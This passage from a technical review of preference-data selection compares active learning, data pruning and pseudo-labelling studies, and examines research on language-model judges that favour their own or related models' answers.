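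They also prove that the ideal sampler picks each example in proportion to its actual loss. With a logarithmic loss, a medical pair has a loss of 4.6 and a pair the scorer gets right with high confidence has a loss of 0.01, so the ideal sampler would pick the medical pair about 460 times as often. Nobody can build this sampler, because the actual loss depends on the missing label. The expected loss under the scorer's own probabilities is its entropy, which is 0.06 for both pairs.

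Removing the bias from the sample does not always produce a better model. In linear regression, the weights that correct the bias brought the fitted line close to the one the fully labelled pool would give. In small neural networks that classified images, they slightly reduced accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A flexible model's loss on its training data understates its true loss, while a sample of unusually hard examples overstates it, so the two errors partly cancel.

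Language models are very flexible, so this result counts against using the weights in preference training. But the experiments measured average performance, which a group as small as the medical pairs would barely affect. The case for weights is stronger when a developer wants to measure a model's error rate, because measurement involves no training and so no risk of overfitting.

### Uncertain examples that teach nothing

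Active learning had a mixed record before anyone applied it to preference data. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested it on models that answer questions about pictures. A wide range of active learning methods failed to beat random selection across five models and four datasets. The methods kept selecting groups of questions that the models could not learn, such as those that require outside knowledge or reading text in the image. Active learning became more efficient as the researchers removed more of these questions from the pool.

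Label noise should cause similar trouble, because a pair on which people disagree stays uncertain however many labels it gets. Mussmann and Liang (2018) studied uncertainty sampling with logistic regression on 21 datasets and found that it saved the most labels where the final classifier made few errors. In their theoretical analysis of a variant of the method, the saving is proportional to one over the final error rate, up to a constant. The saving at a 25% error rate would then be one twenty-fifth of the saving at 1%. Preference data tends to be noisy, so this predicts small gains, although a language model is very different from logistic regression.

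### Asking where the model is confident

Muldrew and colleagues use uncertainty to choose prompts and confidence to choose pairs. In the first stage they estimate the entropy of the policy's answers to a prompt from eight samples:

$$H(x)\approx-\frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}\log\pi(y_i\mid x).$$

Each log-likelihood is a sum over tokens, so prompts that call for long answers tend to have higher entropy scores. In the experiment on summarising Reddit posts, each round started with 8,192 posts, kept the 2,048 with the highest entropy, and requested labels for the 128 pairs with the largest differences in implicit reward.

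The experiments tested each stage separately and together, on two models of about 800 million parameters, with nine runs of each method. Choosing by entropy alone did not clearly improve on random selection. Choosing by reward difference raised the win rate on film reviews from 76% to 82% after 256 labels, and from 88% to 90% after 768. On the Reddit summaries, it raised the rate from 56% to 60% after 512 labels. Adding the entropy stage helped a little on the reviews but not consistently on the summaries.

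An analysis of the selected pairs supports the reasoning behind the method. Many of the pairs with large reward differences were ones where the implicit reward confidently contradicted GPT-4's label, whereas random selection produced a more even spread. DPO gives such pairs extra weight, so they have a large effect on training.

This approach has limitations, however. In the first round, every reward difference is zero, and the methods performed equally well. In later rounds, few labels go to biases that preference training has left unchanged, because those biases barely affect the reward differences. The policy also writes both responses, so if it flatters the user 99% of the time, only about 2% of the pairs on that prompt contain one flattering and one honest answer, and a label on any other pair can't teach the model to prefer honesty.

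*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) uses confidence in the opposite way. When the model is very confident about a pair, the method trains on the model's own label instead of asking a person. In the hypothetical pool, all 40 medical errors would become training data. No one would correct these confident errors, and each update would reinforce them.

### A larger test against random pairs

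*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the two-stage method on newer models: Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each run, the policy wrote several responses to every prompt, and pairs were chosen for labeling either by the two-stage rule or at random. The prompts came from datasets about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction-following (UltraFeedback).

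AI judges supplied the labels. They included three reward models (the weak DeBERTa, the strong Skywork and the safety-trained Beaver) and three sizes of GPT-5. Oh and colleagues ran each setting three times and recorded the win rate against the starting model and the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. Some gaps were large, such as 85% with random pairs against 66% with active selection when GPT-5-mini judged Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness. When GPT-5 judged Qwen2.5-7B, the win rates were 55% with random pairs and 49% with active selection, so active selection did not improve on the starting model. Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models already have most of the knowledge they need and that the models' own responses are informative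 enough without selection.

Active selection was also about 20 times slower, taking 181 seconds instead of 9 for each cycle of selection and training. Three minutes of computing may still cost little compared with a batch of expert labels, so the win rates are the stronger argument against active selection.

The win rates can be misleading. Under the DeBERTa judge, Qwen3-1.7B reached a 98% win rate on harmlessness with random pairs while losing 5.3 points of benchmark accuracy. In an example with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero over 500 training steps, yet the win rate rose above 70%, so the judge evidently scored empty responses higher than the starting model's answers, at least usually.

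### When random selection collapsed

Active selection did clearly better in some of the settings where training was unstable. The table lists every combination in which either method lost more than 9 points of benchmark accuracy on average. The number after ± is the standard deviation over three runs.

| Task and judge | Model | Win rate, random | Accuracy change, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, active |
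|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | −9.55 ± 15.90 | 75.9% | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9% | −12.35 ± 14.08 | 97.4% | −0.39 ± 0.84 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7% | −11.54 ± 16.03 | 96.5% | −0.88 ± 0.95 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 45.9% | −10.44 ± 17.88 | 53.4% | −0.68 ± 0.72 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 42.6% | −9.44 ± 15.78 | 61.5% | −9.50 ± 14.57 |
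| UltraFeedback, Skywork | Gemma-2B | 53.0% | −9.63 ± 17.11 | 56.0% | −9.40 ± 16.83 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | +1.11 ± 0.57 | 43.9% | −9.42 ± 18.90 |

With Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, the score fell 9.55 points under random selection and did not fall under active selection. The large spread suggests that a single run failed, since one loss of about 28 points and two runs with almost no change would produce nearly the same mean and spread. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection may prevent collapses in fragile models and that the benefit shrinks in stronger ones.

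There is little evidence for this. These large losses occurred in six combinations with random selection and three with active selection, and a few failed runs may account for all of them. In the last row, only the active method collapsed. The benefit also doesn't clearly shrink with stronger models, since the gaps for Llama-3.2-3B are about as large as those for Gemma-2B.

Collapses also explain most of the cases in which active selection had the higher win rate. In the 20 combinations without a collapse, random selection led in 16, and active selection led by 2 points or less in the other four.

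### Studies that report gains

Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *COACT*, report much better results with a method that combines outside labels with the model's own. The model answers each question eight times, and its most and least frequent answers become the chosen and rejected responses. In each of four rounds, GPT-5, which is given the correct answers, labels 300 of these pairs. Half of the 300 come from the questions where the model's eight answers agree least.

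The other half are questions on which the model's answers mostly agree, and are meant to catch confident errors. Xu and colleagues pick the questions whose internal representations in the model are farthest from those of questions with labels confirmed in an earlier round. By the fourth round, between 83% and 87% of these selections were wrong, depending on the dataset. When the least consistent answers in the same group were chosen instead, 70% to 74% were wrong. This shows that a developer can find confident errors by searching with something other than the model's confidence.

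The table shows the accuracy of Llama3-8B after four rounds on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and physics (WebInstruct).

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs, outside labels | 34.6% | 12.1% | 9.6% |
| High entropy and small reward difference, outside labels | 39.4% | 13.1% | 14.9% |
| CoAct's selected pairs, outside labels only | 36.4% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
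| Full CoAct | 43.6% | 14.5% | 16.0% |

Most of CoAct's lead on the mathematics tests comes from extra training data. The full method adds questions that the model wrote and pairs that the model labelled, so on GSM8K the model trained on roughly 900 to 1,000 pairs per round instead of 300. Without these additions, training on the pairs CoAct selected beat training on random pairs by 1.8 points on GSM8K and by 3.9 points on WebInstruct, whose test set has only 156 questions. It did no better than random selection on MATH.

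A simpler selection rule did better than CoAct's on all three tests. Xu and colleagues attribute this rule to Muldrew and colleagues, but this version keeps the pairs with the smallest reward differences, while the original keeps those with the largest. The experiment shows that active selection can beat choosing pairs at random, but it doesn't test the original method or show that looking for confident errors is the best use of labels.

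To justify adding the model's labels, the paper proves that N_ai pairs labelled by the model with an error rate of ε are worth N_ai(1 − 2ε)² correctly labelled ones. At an error rate of 20%, 700 of them would be worth 252. The proof assumes that errors fall at random and affect fewer than half of the labels. If the model has a blind spot on some topic, this assumption fails, because nearly all its labels on that topic can be wrong in the same direction.

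Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, also favour near-ties, but they account for how much evidence lies behind each estimate. Their rule requests the pair with the highest value of

$$D(z)-|\hat m(z)|,$$

where m̂(z) is the estimated reward difference for pair z and D(z) is the half-width of its confidence interval. An estimate of 2 with a half-width of 3 scores 1, while an estimate of 0.2 with a half-width of 0.5 scores 0.3. The rule therefore queries the first pair, although plain uncertainty sampling would choose the second. This is a partial answer to the problem of confident errors, since a confident estimate based on little data still attracts a label.

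Across 50 runs, the rule beat random selection and four other methods at predicting human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. When the resulting reward models picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, two outside judges also favoured the rule on average, although some differences were within the margin of error.

Zhao and Jun trained only a linear reward model on top of a frozen language model, which makes the confidence intervals computable. The intervals are valid if human preferences are a linear function of the frozen model's representation of the text. If that representation leaves out whatever makes a response misleading, the interval can be narrow and wrong. The experiments also don't include a policy that learns from the reward model and writes the next round's responses.

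These experiments suggest that selection may help most when labels are few and the model starts out weak. Xu and colleagues used 300 labels a round and questions with definite answers. Their Llama3-8B model started at 24% on GSM8K. Qwen3-4B started at 88%, and all the methods finished within 1.3 points of one another. Muldrew and colleagues also used hundreds of labels and small, older models. Oh and colleagues used newer models and thousands of labels, which judged the quality of open-ended answers.

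### What random selection gives up

The results of Oh and colleagues suggest that a developer with a capable model and plenty of labels gives up little by choosing pairs at random. If so, the developer has little reason to risk the blind spots of a model that chooses which pairs people label. This conclusion covers only one active method and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

The comparison is much less informative about entrenchment. Random and active selection both drew on responses that the policy had written, so the labeller could not see a good answer that the policy never produces. The labels also came from outside the policy in both cases, so they can correct it. If random selection removed a bias affecting 1% of prompts and active selection preserved it, the overall win rate would differ by at most one percentage point, which is less than the usual variation between runs.

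A direct test would start with a model that has a known, confident bias, give each method the same number of labels and measure how much of the bias remains. None of these studies did this. Muldrew and colleagues and Xu and colleagues came closest by counting confident errors among the pairs they selected, but neither group checked after training whether the labels had corrected those errors.

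## Results from data pruning and pseudo-labelling outside alignment

In the filtering experiments, researchers could not count the corrections that each filter discarded, because preference datasets rarely record which labels are right or which groups the pairs concern. This is easier in image classification, where the labels are largely undisputed and researchers can measure a model's accuracy on dogs separately from its accuracy on cars. Most of the work on data pruning and pseudo-labelling in this field dates from 2019 to 2024, before many of the preference filters existed. In data pruning, researchers use a model's scores to choose which examples to drop. In pseudo-labelling, a model labels unlabelled examples and then trains on its own labels.

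### The best pruning rule depends on the amount of data

In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) analysed pruning for the perceptron, a classifier that separates two classes with a straight boundary. A "teacher" perceptron labels random points, so every label is correct. A "probe" perceptron then trains briefly on the data, and the points nearest its boundary count as hard. Keeping the hard points gave a lower error than keeping a random subset of the same size when data were plentiful, but a higher error when data were scarce, where keeping the easy points worked better. Easy points show roughly where the boundary lies, while hard points fix its exact position. The best choice depended on the amount of data in the same way for a neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

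The perceptron theory does not explain the conflict between preference filters well. Gao and colleagues kept the easy pairs of UltraFeedback, and Qi and colleagues kept the hard pairs of the same dataset. The theory also defines data quantity as examples per parameter, so a larger model trained on the same data should need easier examples, but Gao and colleagues found that larger models could use more of the difficult pairs. A pretrained language model already knows much of what it would learn from easy examples, so its parameter count is a poor measure of how much it still has to learn.

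"Hard" also has two meanings in this work. In the theory, hard points are close calls, like preference pairs with a reward gap near zero. For CIFAR-10, Sorscher and colleagues used a score called EL2N, the distance between a network's predicted probabilities and the correct label, averaged over several briefly trained networks. With two classes, the distance is 0 for a confident correct prediction, 0.71 for an even split and 1.41 for a confident mistake. EL2N therefore ranks confident mistakes as hardest, as Qi and colleagues' signed ranking does. Keeping those examples shows where the scorer is wrong if the labels are right, and the theory assumes they always are.

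The theory allows for an inaccurate scorer. If the probe's boundary is 10 degrees off the teacher's, the two disagree on 5.6% of random points, and keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset brings no further benefit. At 20 degrees they disagree on 11%, and the limit rises to 46%. The same formula gives a limit of about 73% for a scorer that is right 80% of the time, so a developer with such a scorer would gain nothing further by dropping more than about a quarter of the data. By this standard, the 10% that Qi and colleagues keep is far too little. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) similarly argues, by another route, that score-based pruning is generally unsuitable when 30% or less of the data remains.

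However, pretraining weakens this objection. Sorscher and colleagues fine-tuned an image model pretrained on a much larger dataset, and using a tenth of CIFAR-10 matched or exceeded using all of it. This setup is closer to preference training than a perceptron trained from scratch is, and the result fits the finding that a random tenth of a preference dataset can work as well as the whole.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, choosing training data with selection rules gained little over choosing it at random. A network trained on all the data had the right class among its top five guesses 90.8% of the time. With 80% of the data, ten selection rules gave accuracies from 89.1% to 90.7%. A random subset of the same size gave 89.9%, which was better than three of the ten rules.

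### Classes that pruning removes

Every rule that Sorscher and colleagues tested on ImageNet made the classes more unequal in size, whether it dropped the easy pictures or the hard ones. In many classes, nearly all the pictures had low difficulty scores, and in others nearly all had high ones, so any cutoff removed pictures mainly from certain classes. The researchers guaranteed each class at least half the pictures it would have kept if all classes had been pruned equally, and results were worse without this guarantee.

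They then removed 20% of ImageNet and compared accuracy class by class, which hardly changed apart from a very small drop in the classes that were already least accurate. In *DRoP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) pruned much more heavily and found larger harms. One rule, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the pictures for which the predicted probability of the correct class fluctuates most during training. In tests with one network on CIFAR-100, it arguably gave the best average accuracy of the rules they compared. But when it kept only 10% of the pictures, it removed entire classes, and it pruned the classes with low accuracy most heavily. Some other rules, including EL2N, were less harmful and slightly improved accuracy on the worst class when pruning was light.

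As a remedy, Vysogorets and colleagues propose setting a quota for each class in proportion to its error rate, then picking pictures at random within the class. If two equally large classes have error rates of 10% and 30% and the developer wants to keep half the data, they keep 25% of the first class and 75% of the second. With half of CIFAR-100 pruned this way, accuracy on the worst class rose from 35.8% to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by less than 6 points.

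A simple example shows why this trade-off arises. Two classes of equal size form bell curves centred at −1 and 1, and the second is twice as wide. The cutoff with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide one. Training on twice as many examples from the wide class moves the cutoff so that both error rates are 9.1%. The wide class's error falls by 3 points, but the average error rises from 8.5% to 9.1%, so a filter tuned on an average win rate would reject the change.

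Vysogorets and colleagues also tried to make pruning fairer by training the scorer with extra weight on the classes it got wrong, then using its EL2N scores to choose the data. The final model had one of the worst biases in the study. The extra weight probably lowered the EL2N scores of examples from those classes, and EL2N pruning drops low-scoring examples because it treats them as easy. Reducing a preference scorer's bias could backfire in the same way under a rule that keeps hard pairs, because the new model would train on fewer of the pairs that had corrected the scorer's bias.

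For preference data, a developer could set quotas by topic instead of by class. This requires a reliable error rate for each topic, and therefore a set of trusted labels. A simple minimum on each topic's share would require only knowing which topic each example belongs to.

### Which text the filters remove

Developers of language models also prune pretraining text. In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 125 million parameters on a random part of a dataset, then used its perplexity on the remaining text to choose half of that text for training models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Keeping the text with the highest perplexity worked best on the Pile, which mixes 22 kinds of source, while keeping the text with mid-range perplexity worked best on Dolma, which comes mostly from web pages.

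Both choices raised the average over 33 tasks but lowered the score for symbolic problem solving. In the table, 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Dataset and model size | Average, all text | Average, pruned | Symbolic problems, all text | Symbolic problems, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile, 1 billion | 13.7 | 15.6 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Pile, 3 billion | 18.6 | 20.7 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Dolma, 1 billion | 13.8 | 15.4 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
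| Dolma, 3 billion | 19.2 | 19.8 | 4.4 | 3.3 |

These models could barely solve symbolic problems, and each result averages only two runs, so the individual drops are weak evidence. But pruning the Pile cut the shares of scientific papers and GitHub code at least threefold and nearly doubled the shares of two collections of general web text, which could explain the drops. The pattern resembles the loss of mathematics ability that Gao and colleagues saw in Mistral.

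Here, a filter that kept surprising text removed specialist material. Code and scientific papers repeat much standard notation and phrasing, which may have made them easy to predict token by token even for a model that could not do the reasoning. Preference filters that use average log-probability could remove technical answers for the same reason, or keep too many of them if the rule favours predictable text. A developer can check for either effect by comparing the number of examples on each topic before and after filtering.

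A pruned model's own perplexity can be a misleading measure of its quality. The smaller pruned model did better on the tasks than it did without pruning, but its perplexity on held-out text from the original Pile was worse, at 8.5 against 7.8. This also limits what *When Less is More* (2023) can establish about scorers. It found that a scorer with 52 billion parameters chose better data than one with 124 million, but it measured this by the trained model's perplexity, which improved by 2.2%.

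Filters can also favour some writers over others. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI described for GPT-3, an early large language model. The filter is a simple classifier that gives high scores to web pages resembling Wikipedia, books and popular online articles. They ran it on 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools and compared each school's average score with the characteristics of its area.

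Articles from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher, though each effect was modest. With the other factors held constant, a doubling of local home values went with an average score one percentage point higher, as did a 17-point increase in the share of adults with a degree. Together, the measured characteristics explained about 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had larger effects. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food.

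Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between articles from factually reliable and unreliable news sources. They did not train a model on the filtered text, and the filter scores text with a separate classifier instead of a language model's likelihoods. The study still shows that a score for resemblance to familiar text can be mistaken for a score of quality, and that outside information about the writers of the text can reveal whom the filter disadvantages.

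### Pseudo-labels and confirmation bias

Pseudo-labelling is closer than data pruning to the methods in which a policy ranks its own responses. A network first trains on a few labelled examples, predicts labels for the rest and then trains on both. It usually updates the predicted labels as training continues, so the process is a closed loop. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) describes its characteristic failure, confirmation bias, in which the network fits its own wrong predictions, becomes more confident in them and then becomes harder to correct.

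They tested two remedies on CIFAR-10. Mixup blends pairs of pictures and their labels, which makes the network less confident. The other remedy repeats the correctly labelled pictures so that every batch of 100 contains at least 16 of them. Without this repetition, a batch would contain only about one, because only 500 of the roughly 50,000 pictures are labelled. The table gives error rates in percent.

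| Method | 500 correct labels | 4,000 correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.4 | 11.4 |
| At least 16 correct labels per batch | 35.1 | 10.9 |
| Mixup | 32.1 | 7.2 |
| Both | 13.7 | 6.9 |

In a slightly different set-up, Arazo and colleagues trained on the correct labels alone and got error rates of 43.6% with 500 labels and 19.3% with 4,000. Plain pseudo-labelling therefore seems to have raised the error rate when the starting network was poor and lowered it when the network was better. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also found that confirmation bias gets worse with fewer labels, and that more accurate pseudo-labels early in training reduce it.

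The benefit of repeating correct labels is consistent with Taori and Hashimoto's bound, in which a larger share of human labels limits how far a bias can grow. Repetition also requires no new labels. It is riskier with preference data, however, because repeating a small set of human labels also repeats any mistakes in them, and people disagree about preferences far more often than about whether a picture shows a dog.

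### Unequal gains between groups

Pseudo-labelling can raise average accuracy and still leave some groups worse off. In *The Rich Get Richer*, Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021) measured this with a benefit ratio for each group:

$$\text{benefit ratio}=\frac{a_{\text{semi}}-a_{\text{baseline}}}{a_{\text{ideal}}-a_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

Here a_baseline is accuracy after training on the few correct labels, a_semi is accuracy after adding pseudo-labels, and a_ideal is accuracy when every example has a correct label. A group that goes from 60% to 70% when 80% was possible has a benefit ratio of 50%. A negative ratio means that pseudo-labelling lowered the group's accuracy.

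Across several image and text datasets, groups with higher starting accuracy tended to have higher benefit ratios. This is because a network that starts out good at recognising cars labels most of the unlabelled cars correctly and learns from them, but if it is poor at recognising dogs, it trains on many wrong dog labels.

Zhu and colleagues also derive a break-even point by comparing upper bounds on the error with and without pseudo-labels. For a group with 100 correct labels among 10,000 examples, pseudo-labelling gives the lower bound only if fewer than about 27% of the pseudo-labels are wrong. With 1,000 correct labels, the threshold falls to about 7%, because the group has less to gain from extra data. The bounds are worst-case guarantees at 95% confidence, so real thresholds will differ.

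One of their tests used comments that mention people of different races, which a model had to classify as toxic or non-toxic. With 400 labels sampled at random, pseudo-labelling lowered accuracy for three of the eight combinations of race and toxicity. The benefit ratio was −14% for non-toxic comments mentioning Latino people and 29% for non-toxic comments mentioning white people. Balancing the groups in both the labelled and unlabelled data left one negative ratio, and balancing with 800 labels left none. The standard deviation of the ratios fell from 19 to 15 and then to 8 points.

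The groups that lost out differed between settings, so the individual ratios are probably noisy. The link between starting accuracy and later gains is better supported, and it should carry over to a policy that labels its own pairs, because it depends only on how often those labels are right. It is hard to measure, though, because calculating the benefit ratio requires the accuracy that fully correct labels would give, which may not exist for preferences on which people disagree.

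### Giving more weight to the mistakes

Filters such as Selective DPO drop examples that the scorer gets wrong. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) instead gives such examples more weight. It trains a first model for a limited number of steps, collects the training examples that this model misclassifies, and trains a second model on a dataset that repeats those examples many times.

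The method targets groups in which a shortcut fails. In Waterbirds, one of the four datasets tested, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. An ordinary model learns to rely on the background and misclassifies waterbirds on land. A high proportion of the pictures it gets wrong are therefore ones that would correct it. Averaged over the four datasets, the method raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points and lowered average accuracy by 4.2. The gain closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and a method that uses the group label of every training example.

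These results are the clearest evidence that the examples a model gets wrong can be the most valuable for correcting a bias, but they depend on the labels being mostly right. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, 500 of them from a minority group, and each example has one of two possible labels. The first model is right on 97% of the majority and 30% of the minority. The table shows which examples it would flag as mistakes, first with perfect labels and then with a random 20% of the labels reversed, assuming the model's accuracy stays the same.

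| | All labels correct | 20% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Examples flagged | 635 | 2,381 |
| Share from the minority group | 55% | 13% |
| Share with a wrong label | 0% | 79% |

Repeating the flagged examples mainly helps the minority when labels are perfect, but at a noise level common in preference data it mainly repeats wrong labels. Dropping them instead would cut the overall share of wrong labels from 20% to under 2%. But only 190 of the 500 minority examples would remain, and 37% of those would have wrong labels, a larger share than before, because the filter keeps the minority labels that agree with the model's bias.

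The method also depends on the first model making the right mistakes. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) points out that the method can fail if the first model overfits, since a model that has memorised every label makes no mistakes to flag. Stopping the first model's training early is meant to prevent this. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) presents a later method that trains different parts of the model on separate portions of the data. It consistently compared well with *Just Train Twice*.

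The idea would be hardest to apply to preference training at the tuning stage. Liu and colleagues chose when to stop training the first model and how often to repeat the examples it got wrong by checking accuracy on the worst-performing group in a small validation set, and they found group labels in that set essential. For preference data, a developer would need a similar set of trusted pairs, sorted by the bias they test, such as flattery or a preference for long answers. This set could help correct biases the developer already suspects, but not those nobody has thought to include.

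## Measurements of how far models favour text they find probable

Pseudo-labels do the most harm when a model's mistakes are biased in one direction. Researchers suspect that language models favour text they find probable, including their own. This would be harmless if probable text were better, so several groups have tried to measure whether models favour it more than its quality deserves. Nearly all of them tested models acting as judges, which read answers and rate them or pick the better one. Applying their results to likelihood scores requires further argument.

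### Two explanations for self-preference

A model shows self-preference when it rates its own answers, or those of related models, above equally good answers by others. Two papers from 2024 explain it differently.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, attributed models' preference for their own answers to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a model finds a text. They had eight models judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people had already voted for the better answer, and grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Of the six judges with available perplexities, four favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For most judges, verdicts at a given perplexity difference were similar whether or not the judge had written one of the answers.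 The test leaves out GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, because its perplexities were not available.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed instead that models favour their own text because they recognise it. In tests on summaries of news articles, GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and two other models 73.5% of the time. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could do so more than 90% of the time, and self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition.

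Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove causation. To rule out side effects of fine-tuning, they also fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, and these models fell on the same line. But the result would look the same if some general change, such as greater confidence, affected both scores.

If judges favour their own text because they find it probable, likelihood scores should have the same bias. The scores may lack this bias if judges instead favour text they recognise as their own, because authorship affects a log-likelihood only through how probable the text is. Both explanations could be true, since a model might recognise its own writing by how predictable it is.

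### Telling bias from quality

Wataoka and colleagues measured self-preference by taking how often a judge agreed with people who preferred its own answer and subtracting how often it agreed with people who preferred the other answer. GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time in the first case and 42.5% in the second, a difference of 52 percentage points.

This measure can make a skilled judge look biased. Suppose a judge writes the better answer in 90% of pairs, and the judge and the human voters each misjudge 10% of pairs, independently. The judge has no self-preference, but it agrees with 89% of the votes for its own answers and only 50% of the votes against them, because half of the votes against them are mistakes. This gives it a bias score of 39 points. The same judge would score −39 if it wrote the worse answer in 90% of pairs. This may partly explain why GPT-4, which won 88% of the votes on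 its answers, had the highest score, while three weaker models had negative scores.

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate self-preference from quality. They measured self-preference as the share of comparisons that a judge awards to itself, minus the share that three other strong models award to it. Qwen2.5-72B awarded itself 52.3% of its comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B, which was more than the 50.0% the Llama model awarded it but less than the 54.5% the three outside models did. By this measure Qwen showed no self-preference, although the two judges' figures alone would have suggested some.

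Many models still favoured their own answers by this measure, including some that had not yet been trained as assistants. For one of the models without assistant training, Llama-3.1-8B, the bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points when another model rewrote both answers in the same style. Style therefore seems to be part of what judges favour. The drop fits either explanation, because rewriting an answer makes it both less familiar to the judge and harder for the judge to recognise as its own.

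Larger models had much less bias. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters had a bias score of 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for one with 14 billion. Some of this difference is probably because the smaller model is worse at judging. A judge that chose at random would pick its own output in 50% of comparisons, so if that output deserved to win only 8%, the judge's bias score would be 42 even though it had no preference for its own output.

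### A test with four model families

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied how judges treat answers from related models, and recorded the probability each judge assigned to each answer. Four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) each supplied an answer to each of 194 prompts. A judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders, and no judge was given its own answers. With six pairs per prompt, this made 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments.

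The gap between a judge's support for its own family's answers and its support for other families' answers can reflect the quality of the answers as well as bias. By this measure, Qwen has a bias of 16 points and Yi has none, but Qwen also wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, so even a fair judge from the Qwen family would favour Qwen. Across the four families, the measure correlated at 0.95 with ability, as estimated from wins and losses.

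The algebra shows where the confusion comes from. The average support that judge family j gives to answers from family c is

$$P(j,c)=\tfrac12+b_c+\gamma_{jc},$$

where b_c is the general strength of family c's answers and γ_jc is the extra support they get from judge j in particular. The strengths add up to zero, and so do the extra terms for each judge and for each family of answers. Comparing a judge's support for its own family f with its support for the other three therefore gives 4/3 × (b_f + γ_ff), which mixes strength with bias. Awuni and colleagues instead keep the answers fixed and change the judge. Comparing the support for family f's answers from its own judge with the support from the other three judges gives 4/3 × γ_ff, and the strength drops out.

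The table gives the results, with support in percent and the two measures in percentage points.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Same-family advantage | Obvious measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 | −0.4 |

All four families have an advantage, averaging 6.7 points. The true preference may be larger, because Awuni and colleagues counted a pair as a tie when the judge picked different winners in the two orders. This happened for 55% of pairs, and counting them as ties removes any family preference along with the effect of order.

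The advantage remained after statistical controls for ability, answer length and similarity of style. Those controls come mostly from the models, so Awuni and colleagues also used human labels. Two people with graduate training in language processing compared 400 pairs without knowing which models had written them. On 248 pairs where they agreed, adding their verdict to the statistical model changed the same-family coefficient only from 0.370 to 0.382. This is good evidence that a simple difference in quality does not explain the advantage, although the two people agreed on only two thirds of the pairs, so they could have missed smaller differences.

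Judges' preference for answers from their own family was closely related to likelihood. Answers from a judge's own family had an average log-probability of −0.69 per token under that judge, compared with −1.38 for other answers (perplexities of about 2 and 4). Without likelihood in the statistical model, the same-family coefficient was 0.299, which would raise an even chance of winning to 57%. Including the difference in likelihood lowered the coefficient by 61%, to 0.116, which would raise an even chance to 53%.

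Awuni and colleagues call this reduction descriptive, not causal. A judge and a related model might have similar standards for a good answer, which would make the related model's answers both more predictable to the judge and rated more highly by it. In nonlinear models like this one, a coefficient can also change when researchers add a variable unrelated to family. Awuni and colleagues recommend, but did not run, a causal test that would vary how predictable answers are while holding their quality constant.

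### Preferences that perplexity does not explain

If perplexity caused all self-preference, the bias should disappear among answers that are equally predictable to the judge. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using judges that check an answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria. For programming problems, the criteria were tests that a computer can run, so nobody had to estimate quality. They compared the rate at which a judge passed its own failures with the rate at which it passed those of unrelated models. A judge that passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of the others' has a ratio of 1.5.

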